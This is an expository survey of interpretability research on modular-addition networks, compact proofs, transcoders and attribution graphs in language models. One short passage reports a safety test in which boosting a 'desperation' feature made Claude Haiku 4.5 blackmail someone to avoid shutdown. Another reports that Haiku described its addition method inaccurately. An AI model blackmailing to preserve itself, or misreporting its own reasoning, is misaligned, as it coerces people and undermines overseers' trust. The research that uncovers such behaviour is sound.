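By 2023, researchers had formulas for the output of both kinds of network, but neither account explained how the MLP layer computed its part. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of sines and cosines to the neurons, and 433 of the 512 matched well at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the fitted values raised the loss by only 3%. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every pair of inputs and confirmed that it turns the half-angle w(a + b)/2 into the full angle w(a + b). These component models do well on the fit test, and the substitution also tests them by intervention. Yet a single neuron in these networks can't double an angle, because it can only take a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero.

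Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how 512 such neurons do this together. They studied fixed-attention networks with P = 59, focusing on one with main frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nearly every neuron in it worked at one of these frequencies, so two angles were enough to describe its behaviour. The input phase φ determines which midpoint directions activate the neuron, and the output phase determines which answers it supports. They found that the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and that the input phases were spread roughly evenly round the circle.

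Those two regularities are enough to derive the layer's behaviour. For neuron i, the weighted sum of the inputs is proportional to

½ · [cos(wa + φᵢ) + cos(wb + φᵢ)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)

The first factor on the right is the same for every neuron at this frequency, so its size can move outside the clipping function σ. Multiplying by the neuron's output weight for answer c and adding up the neurons gives

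score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · Σᵢ vᵢ · σ(± cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(wc + 2φᵢ)

where vᵢ is a positive number set by the size of the neuron's weights, and the sign is that of cos(w(a − b)/2). With many neurons and evenly spread phases, this sum approximates an integral over all phases φ. To solve it, take the plus sign, let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ and δ = w(a + b − c), and note that the clipped cosine is zero outside −π/2 to π/2:

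∫ σ(cos θ) · cos(2θ − δ) dθ

= cos δ · ∫ cos θ · cos 2θ dθ + sin δ · ∫ cos θ · sin 2θ dθ

= ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first integral in the middle line is ⅔. The second is 0, because its negative and positive halves cancel. The result is the same with the minus sign, because adding half a turn to θ reverses the sign of cos θ and leaves cos(2θ − δ) unchanged. So the layer produces the Pizza's score. The angle doubles because each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase.

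This layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, as students learn to do in school. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase and whose width comes from its weights. Even a few rectangles work surprisingly well. The table shows 1 + 1 modulo 7 with five neurons, at phases of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees and with equal widths. Only two neurons are active for this sum.

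| Candidate answer c | Exact integral | Five neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| **2** | **0.67** | **0.71** |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| 6 | −0.60 | −0.65 |

As with the staircase light, labeling each neuron accurately, in this case with its frequency and phase, would not show what the layer does. The addition depends on how the phases are spread across the whole group of neurons and on how the input and output phases are related.

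Later theory supports this picture. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the network also works if each neuron has independent random phases for a and b, and an output phase equal to their sum. The probability of a correct answer then tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how training produces neurons with a single frequency, and shows how the random starting weights determine each neuron's frequency.

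### What the integral made it possible to bound

Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every input. The curve the rectangles approximate is never steeper than 2, so at any point it differs from its rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass over the neurons. The resulting bound doesn't depend on a, b or c, so it holds for all their values.

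For the main network, the guaranteed error bound, including the small departures from exact phase doubling, was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues found by brute force that the actual error was between 3% and 5%. A bound below 100% is better than knowing nothing about the layer, but these bounds are far above the actual error. They attribute the difference to the way rectangles that are too crowded in one place make up for gaps nearby, which they still don't understand. The bounds also leave out some small terms, so they don't guarantee that the network answers any particular sum correctly.

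They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starts. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, and in 78 of those the phases doubled closely at every main frequency. So the full pattern holds in about half of the networks, and looser versions hold in most of the rest.

The work also turned up a flaw in the Pizza account. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the main network's scores, the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance and the Clock formula 98%, even though this was supposed to be a Pizza network. The reason lies in a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice its main one. It adds a term proportional to

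−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the Pizza's factor falls to 0.22, but the first part of this term is +0.90, so that part supports the right answer where the main frequency is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such partner frequencies in the embedding but thought they contributed little to the final predictions.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Yip and colleagues judged their explanation by what it let them prove with little computation. They took this standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. This proof gives the exact accuracy but, like a full trace of the network's arithmetic, requires no understanding. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that computation,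 so a better explanation should give a shorter proof, a tighter guarantee, or both.

Gross and colleagues tried this on a simpler task than addition. Their networks took four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and 151 of them averaged 99.92% accuracy. Their short explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to.

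They wrote 102 proof strategies that used varying amounts of this explanation. Each combines a computation on the weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof assumes the worst case.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
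| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding up worst cases | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a network of this kind that is right on a suitable set of simpler lists must also be right on the more varied lists built from them. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less, because the real networks follow it only approximately. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that followed the explanation more closely. A measure of understanding should show this pattern, though the relationship was fairly loose.

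The main obstacle is what they call *compounding structureless error*. An explanation of a trained network always leaves a remainder with no visible pattern. Suppose a hundred such remainders each shift a score by 0.01, up or down at random. Together they will typically shift it by about 0.1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, a shift of that size doesn't change the outcome. But a proof has to allow for all hundred shifting the score in the same direction, by a total of 1, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

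Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their tiny networks. The table of attention strengths, a product of several weight matrices, was very close to the simple pattern in their explanation, and its strongest component was about 620 times the size of the next. But when they simplified the matrices one at a time and assumed the worst about how the leftovers combined, the error bound grew by orders of magnitude and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small, and suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case. This standard is weaker than proof, and deductive estimates adopt it too.

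### Proofs that failed, and proofs without an author

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a task for which two competing explanations had already been published. Their networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Doing one of the 120 possible rearrangements after another gives another rearrangement, so the task resembles modular addition, except that the order of the inputs matters. They found structure that was missing from both explanations and used it to build an idealised version of each network, symmetrical enough that a single run checks every input. They then bounded how far the real network could differ from this version.

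The resulting proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of them. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, for instance by lacking some of the required neurons. They hadn't known about this gap before the proofs failed.

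Wu and colleagues also turned one of the older explanations into a proof, but the accuracy it could guarantee was 0% for every network. Earlier work had supported that explanation with causal interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still appeared to support it. A wrong explanation can therefore pass an intervention test if a different mechanism would produce the same results. A failed proof doesn't necessarily show that an explanation is wrong either, because whoever translates the explanation into mathematics may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

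*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability work, credits compact proofs with scoring an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity together. So far, though, people had written each proof by hand for a single kind of toy network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate one automatically, at least in principle, and tries the approach on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The proof starts from a *crosscoder*, a trained network that describes the activations at many layers with one shared list of sparse features. The error then passes from layer to layer:

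error after layer l ≤ Kₗ · (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch the difference between two inputs. If every K were 2, an error from one layer could be sixteen times as large four layers later.

Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron, because σ then responds to their total and their effects can't be calculated separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's feature input on average. A penalty during training raised this to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. That should make proofs easier, since a verifier could follow one feature per neuron and treat the rest as a small correction. But the method doesn't yet have a worked-out interaction measure for attention, and the errors still compound. The bounds are informative about a single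 MLP layer, but not about the accuracy of the whole model.

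## Replacing layers with sparse approximations

Most researchers who train sparse substitutes for parts of a language model want to trace how the model gets from a particular prompt to its next word, not to prove how accurate the substitutes are. The MLP layers make tracing difficult because a path through a single layer can involve thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore often replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, which has many more units but uses only a few for any one token.

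### How a transcoder imitates a layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. For an MLP layer's input x, their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each number in z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of W_enc, its *encoder vector*, determines which inputs activate it. Its column of W_dec, the *decoder vector*, is what it adds to the output. An ordinary MLP layer has the same form, but training keeps nearly all of a transcoder's features at zero on any given token. The loss has two terms:

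loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the layer's. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the features' total activation. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active, since an activation of 10 is penalized twice as much as one of 5. Many later transcoders have no such penalty and instead keep the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also adds a linear connection from input to output, so the features account for what a linear map can't.

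A sparse autoencoder can have the same architecture and penalty as a transcoder, but it learns to reconstruct the vector it receives, so the first term of its loss is ‖x − SAE(x)‖². If researchers train one on an MLP layer's output, it can show that the output contains something like "Polish surname", but not what in the input made the layer produce that. A transcoder feature shows both, because its encoder vector applies to the layer's input and its decoder vector to the output.

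Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoder and autoencoder features were about equally readable. They judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared the methods where the right answer was known. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. They then trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer and matched each neuron's true output vector to the closest learned vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. This is good evidence for choosing transcoders over autoencoders, but the layer was unusually easy to imitate because it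 was already sparse and the transcoder had exactly as many units as the layer had neurons.

### Two factors for every connection

Suppose a feature before an MLP layer, with activation z, affects a feature after the layer through a single neuron that computes ReLU(2z − 3). Raising z from 0 to 1 changes nothing because the neuron stays at zero, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the neuron's activation. The strength of the connection therefore depends on the input, and a typical autoencoder feature acts through many neurons, each with its own threshold.

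Transcoders let researchers skip the neurons. If feature i has decoder vector dᵢ and feature j in a later layer has encoder vector eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

contribution = zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt, while the dot product depends only on the weights. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to the input of feature j when zᵢ is 4, and nothing when feature i is inactive. Feature j still applies a nonlinearity, its threshold, but now to a sum whose terms researchers can list.

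The input-independent factor lets researchers learn about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in GPT-2 small's first layer by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature evidently responds to certain European surnames, mostly Polish ones. An experiment on a single sentence could have shown that a Polish surname mattered in that sentence, but not whether an English one would have had the same effect.

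To find a circuit, the researchers started from one feature, kept the earlier features that contributed most to it, and did the same for each of those. They could also trace contributions through attention heads if they took the amount of attention between two positions as given.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a larger version of this method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ is

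ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) · aₖ, for k from 1 to ℓ

where aₖ holds the activations of the features at layer k. Each feature thus has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits, because models often repeat the same information in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version collapsed these into features at the first layer. For a prompt about capitals, the average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter path is easier to read, but it makes the substitute's connections different from the original's.

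The sparsity penalty is different too:

penalty = λ · Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is feature i's decoder vectors joined together, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty almost stops growing once a feature passes a certain strength. This brings the penalty close to a count of active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

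Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's outputs and ran the result as a replacement model, which directly tests whether the component models work when combined. The replacement's most likely next token matched the research model's in about 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on all text would probably be higher. Errors compound from layer to layer, so the match was still low for a substitute with an average error of 11.5%.

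### Drawing the graph for one prompt

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a *local replacement model*, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gives to each earlier position
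- the numbers by which the network divides the residual stream to keep its size under control (*normalisation*)
- the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it, at every layer and position

They hold the first two fixed and add the third back as constants, so the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The constants guarantee this match however badly the transcoder performs, so it isn't evidence for the explanation.

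After this freezing, the only remaining nonlinearity is in the features, so the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions. An *attribution graph* shows these sums. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and *error nodes*, which represent the added constants. An edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another, including any that passes through the frozen attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they can't be traced back to earlier nodes.

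Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues make all edge weights positive and scale those entering each node to add up to 1. If the matrix A holds the scaled weights, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

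where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. People then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. In a prompt about an invented acronym, for instance, three features active on the word "Digital" all mattered only because it begins with D.

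Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter. The *completeness score* is the share of input to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. For one example prompt, the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence began at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

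The second score falls much faster because the gaps compound at each step of a path. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at every step, only 51% of the influence on a three-step path traces back to the prompt. Results are better on some small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

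A graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers check it against the original model. They usually reverse the sign of a group of features and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Some agreement is automatic because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that produced the edge. The informative tests involve indirect effects, where feature A should affect feature C through feature B. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when the first was ablated. In the case studies, though, the researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes a successful check more likely.

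In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to many kinds of behaviour in Haiku. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest of the examples because researchers can test a feature on every problem of the same kind. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. For these prompts, the plot shows every case where the feature is active, so researchers don't have to guess from excerpts.

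The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has several parallel paths. Some compute the approximate size of the answer, and another computes its last digit.

| Path | Features for the numbers | Features for the pair | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

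Neither path gives the answer alone. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The features for pairs work like entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for having them. Before its threshold, a feature that receives the two numbers separately has an input of the form u(a) + v(b) plus a constant. It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

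A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left of the equation are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, which means the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum in one step. The model needs intermediate features, such as one for 6 and 9 and another for 7 and 8, which both activate a feature for "ends in 5".

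Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the 2 coming from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph was therefore better at predicting which part of the answer would change than at predicting the new digit. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path.

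Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, which had no plus sign, where the model had to predict the year for volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A label based on sums thus predicted how an intervention would change a citation, which is much stronger evidence for the label than a good fit to the original prompts.

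Unlike the adder in the first section, none of these paths carries a 1. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method, with the carry. The researchers had also been misled at first, when they concluded from ordinary text excerpts that the feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5". They corrected this only after seeing the plot of all 10,000 sums, and most features in a language model have no such plot.

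### Measuring the damage in training compute

The loss of a replacement model is hard to interpret on its own. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaced every MLP layer in a 410-million-parameter model of cell biology with transcoders. The loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 when the layers were removed altogether. The transcoders therefore recovered 79% of what the layers contribute, a figure that is high mainly because removing the layers raises the loss so much. A loss of 2.48 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 12 tokens, and 4.63 to choosing among about 100.

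A more meaningful comparison is with a worse model. Language models improve fairly predictably as developers spend more computation on training them, roughly according to

L(C) = L∞ + k / C^α

where C is the training compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and k and α are constants fitted to a family of models. Researchers can use this curve to find how much compute would produce an ordinary model with the same loss as the replacement. As a fraction of the original's compute, it is

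equivalent fraction = [ (L_original − L∞) / (L_replaced − L∞) ]^(1/α)

Suppose L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.15, and replacing the layers raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, while removing them raises it to 10. The replacement then recovers almost 99% of the difference between 10 and 2.0. But the equivalent fraction is (0.3/0.4)^6.67, or about 0.15, so the network with replaced layers is only as good as a model trained with about 15% of the compute.

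When OpenAI inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. The autoencoder replaced the activations at only one point in the network, whereas a replacement model replaces every MLP layer. The comparison depends on how well the curve relating loss to compute fits, and it measures only how much the loss increases. A replacement and a smaller model with the same loss can fail on quite different text.

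A transcoder can also imitate a layer more accurately than another approximation but be a worse replacement for it. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the strongest neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B and trained a simple linear correction for the output. Transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's with the corrected neurons. Some of what the transcoders learned to reproduce evidently made little difference to the model's behaviour.

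Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. These copies made up around half of the active features in late layers across 13 open transcoders, while the other features varied more between training runs. Transcoder features still responded more specifically to two-word phrases than neurons did. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature was most active on the phrase itself 76% of the time, and the neuron almost never was.

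### Open tools, and which features steer

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters and has a version that runs in a web browser. They used it to repeat one of Anthropic's best-known examples on the small open model Gemma-2 2B. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas before it answers "Austin". When they suppressed those features and boosted features for California, the most likely answer became "Sacramento".

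In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the same library to study whether the open Qwen-3 models plan a word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" only if it is already going to output "accountant" next. The 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant" at that point, and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Smaller models often wrongly chose "a", but multiplying their planning features by five greatly improved their results, while multiplying random features did not. The same interventions hardly affected cases where "a" was right, probably because "a" is the usual choice.

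Other groups have applied the method to images and to written reasoning. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes both text and images, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies it to image classifiers. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it targeted in the image generator FLUX.1 and got pictures with the same layout and style but different fine detail. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses transcoder graphs to look for errors in a Llama model's written reasoning.

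A feature can be active on a prompt and have the right label without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for green that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. They had similar top excerpts and promoted similar tokens, but suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second didn't change it. The difference was that the first connected to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. Suppressing the second feature did change the answer when the question was about green's code.

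Finding these connections takes some care, because two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active together. The researchers therefore weighted each connection by how the features behave on real text:

weighted connection = (dᵢ · eⱼ) · mean(aᵢ · aⱼ) / mean(aⱼ)

For a cross-layer feature, dᵢ is the sum of its decoder vectors for the layers before feature j. If i and j are never active together, the result is zero.

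To test whether this helps in general, they took ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group affected the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank them. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With top excerpts alone, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.446 when they added the tokens each feature promotes, 0.381 when they added the weighted connections instead, and 0.355 with everything. Ten groups is a small sample and even the best score is poor, but the result suggests that the usual way of labelling features reveals little about what they do.

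The same approach helped with a safety test in which an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally refuses to do this. Several of its features seemed to be about desperation. Most of these connected to features for talking about desperation, but one connected to features for acting on it, and it was the only one of them that made the model blackmail when boosted.

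### Why attention looks where it does

The largest gap in these graphs comes from freezing the attention patterns. A graph can show what information a head moved between positions, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt", which is the important step.

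For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after the letter B. The graph does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Attention is harder to break down because a head's score for two positions depends on pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 active features at each position, a single score involves 55,225 pairs. Hanna and colleagues mention newer work that adds sparse autoencoders to cover attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks up the weights, which allows it to treat attention and MLP layers in the same way.

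The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by a familiar name. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know to look for these features, which aren't in the graph. Unusual prompts can also fill much of a graph with error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

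Combining graphs from different prompts is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even more specific features. Someone who had worked out how Haiku arrives at "during" in one prompt would have to start again with different features in the next.

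## When a replacement computes the answer differently

An attribution graph shows the steps by which a set of transcoders reaches an answer. It explains the original model only if the original's MLP layers take the same steps. Training doesn't ensure this, because the loss depends only on a transcoder's output and on how active its features are. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this the problem of mechanistic faithfulness, and admits underestimating it when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A transcoder describes a computation, which it can get wrong even when its outputs are right. An autoencoder describes only what a layer's activations contain, and does so accurately if its features are readable and add up to the activations.

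Olah also gives a reason why a transcoder's computation can't differ too much from the original network's. A transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has only one nonlinear step to turn that layer's true input into its true output. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. But a transcoder can still compute a single layer's output somewhat differently from the way the layer does.

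### A layer that takes absolute values

Olah's example is a layer that receives a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, most of the numbers are zero and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer finds the original neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), come up again and again, in one experiment 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a new feature, which adds to the output

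p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

This feature is active only when the first three numbers are all large, and it raises all three outputs together. The original layer has no equivalent and processes p like any other input. The transcoder still has features for the three separate numbers, but these have rotated so that they no longer respond to p.

A simplified version with round weights shows where the two computations part. For inputs that aren't negative, the first output is

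original: y₁ = ReLU(x₁)

transcoder: ŷ₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and the second and third outputs follow the same pattern.

| First three numbers | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The original needs three active neurons for p, while the transcoder needs one active feature. If p makes up 5% of the data, that saves 0.1 active features per input on average. But the transcoder gives a wrong answer when only two of the first three numbers are nonzero, or when all three are nonzero in an input other than p. If each number is nonzero 1% of the time, this happens in about 0.03% of the other inputs, so it would barely affect the result of a fit test on ordinary data.

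Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determines whether the memorising feature forms. Language models do memorise some passages, and a feature for such a passage can be faithful to the model, but it is unfaithful if only the transcoder has memorised the passage. Olah presents these results as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

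### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The third row of the table suggests a remedy. Lowering the first number in the original changes only the first output, while in the transcoder it pulls down all three. A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at the point p, the two Jacobians are

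original: (1 0 0), (0 1 0), (0 0 1)

transcoder: (1 1 1), (1 1 1), (1 1 1)

Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training, the squared difference between the Jacobians summed over all entries:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty here is 6 because six entries are off by 1. In a real layer the table has millions of entries, so it takes less compute to nudge the inputs to both layers in the same random direction and compare how their outputs change. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant. With *Jacobian matching*, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three separate numbers stayed slightly rotated.

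The method has weaknesses. Training could make the Jacobians match artificially by using features with very large weights and very high thresholds. Such a feature can be barely active, adding almost nothing to the sparsity penalty, while still contributing a steep slope. A perfect match also might not be desirable. If the original layer spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also help represent other features, and when they are active they make the layer slightly sensitive to those features too. Olah regards this extra sensitivity as a by-product of superposition that a good transcoder should leave out. Finally, a Jacobian covers only small changes around the inputs tested, so the replacement may still behave differently from the original further away.

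Real transcoders match their layers' Jacobians poorly. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues give one reason in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. A transcoder with 88 active features can respond to changes in at most 88 independent directions, a limit the original layer doesn't have. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. The paper proposes instead a layer of units that are rarely active but apply a whole matrix to the input when they are. This layer matched the Jacobian better and reconstructed the output more accurately, though it is often harder to say what one of its units does.

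At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer it replaces, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy single neurons, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. When they trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starts, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. If most of a transcoder's features described something in the layer, we would expect more of them to appear in both.

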